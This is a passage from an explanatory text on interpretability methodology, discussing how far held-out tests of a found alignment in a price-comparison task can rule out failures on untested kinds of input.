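Held-out contexts were not used to find the alignment, but the researcher still chose them. If they are a random sample from a well-defined population, such as all currencies in a database, we can draw conclusions about the rest of that population. Suppose an alignment passes in all of 20 randomly chosen currencies. An alignment that fails in 14 per cent of currencies would still have about a 5 per cent chance of doing this. So even after a perfect record, we can't confidently rule out failure in up to about one currency in seven, however many swaps we run in each. More swaps make each currency's score more precise, but we have to test more currencies to learn about the variation between them.

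No such calculation exists for a new type of context. Twenty currencies with prices under 20 are not a sample from a population that includes a price of 45,000 lira, a price written in words or a question about which of two items is cheaper. The lowest held-out score is therefore the worst result only among the changes somebody thought to test, and an untested change could produce a lower score.

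Repeating the same tests would not help either. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses whether a translation model uses gender directly or uses a person's profession as a proxy for it. Both interpretations are reproducible, and only their different predictions about unfamiliar inputs can decide between them. In the price task, "compares prices" and "compares prices with at most two digits before the decimal point" agree on every prompt under 20, so every score in the table would be the same for both. A researcher can add prices of 100 or more to the list of contexts, but has to think of the difference first, because the scores do not reveal it.
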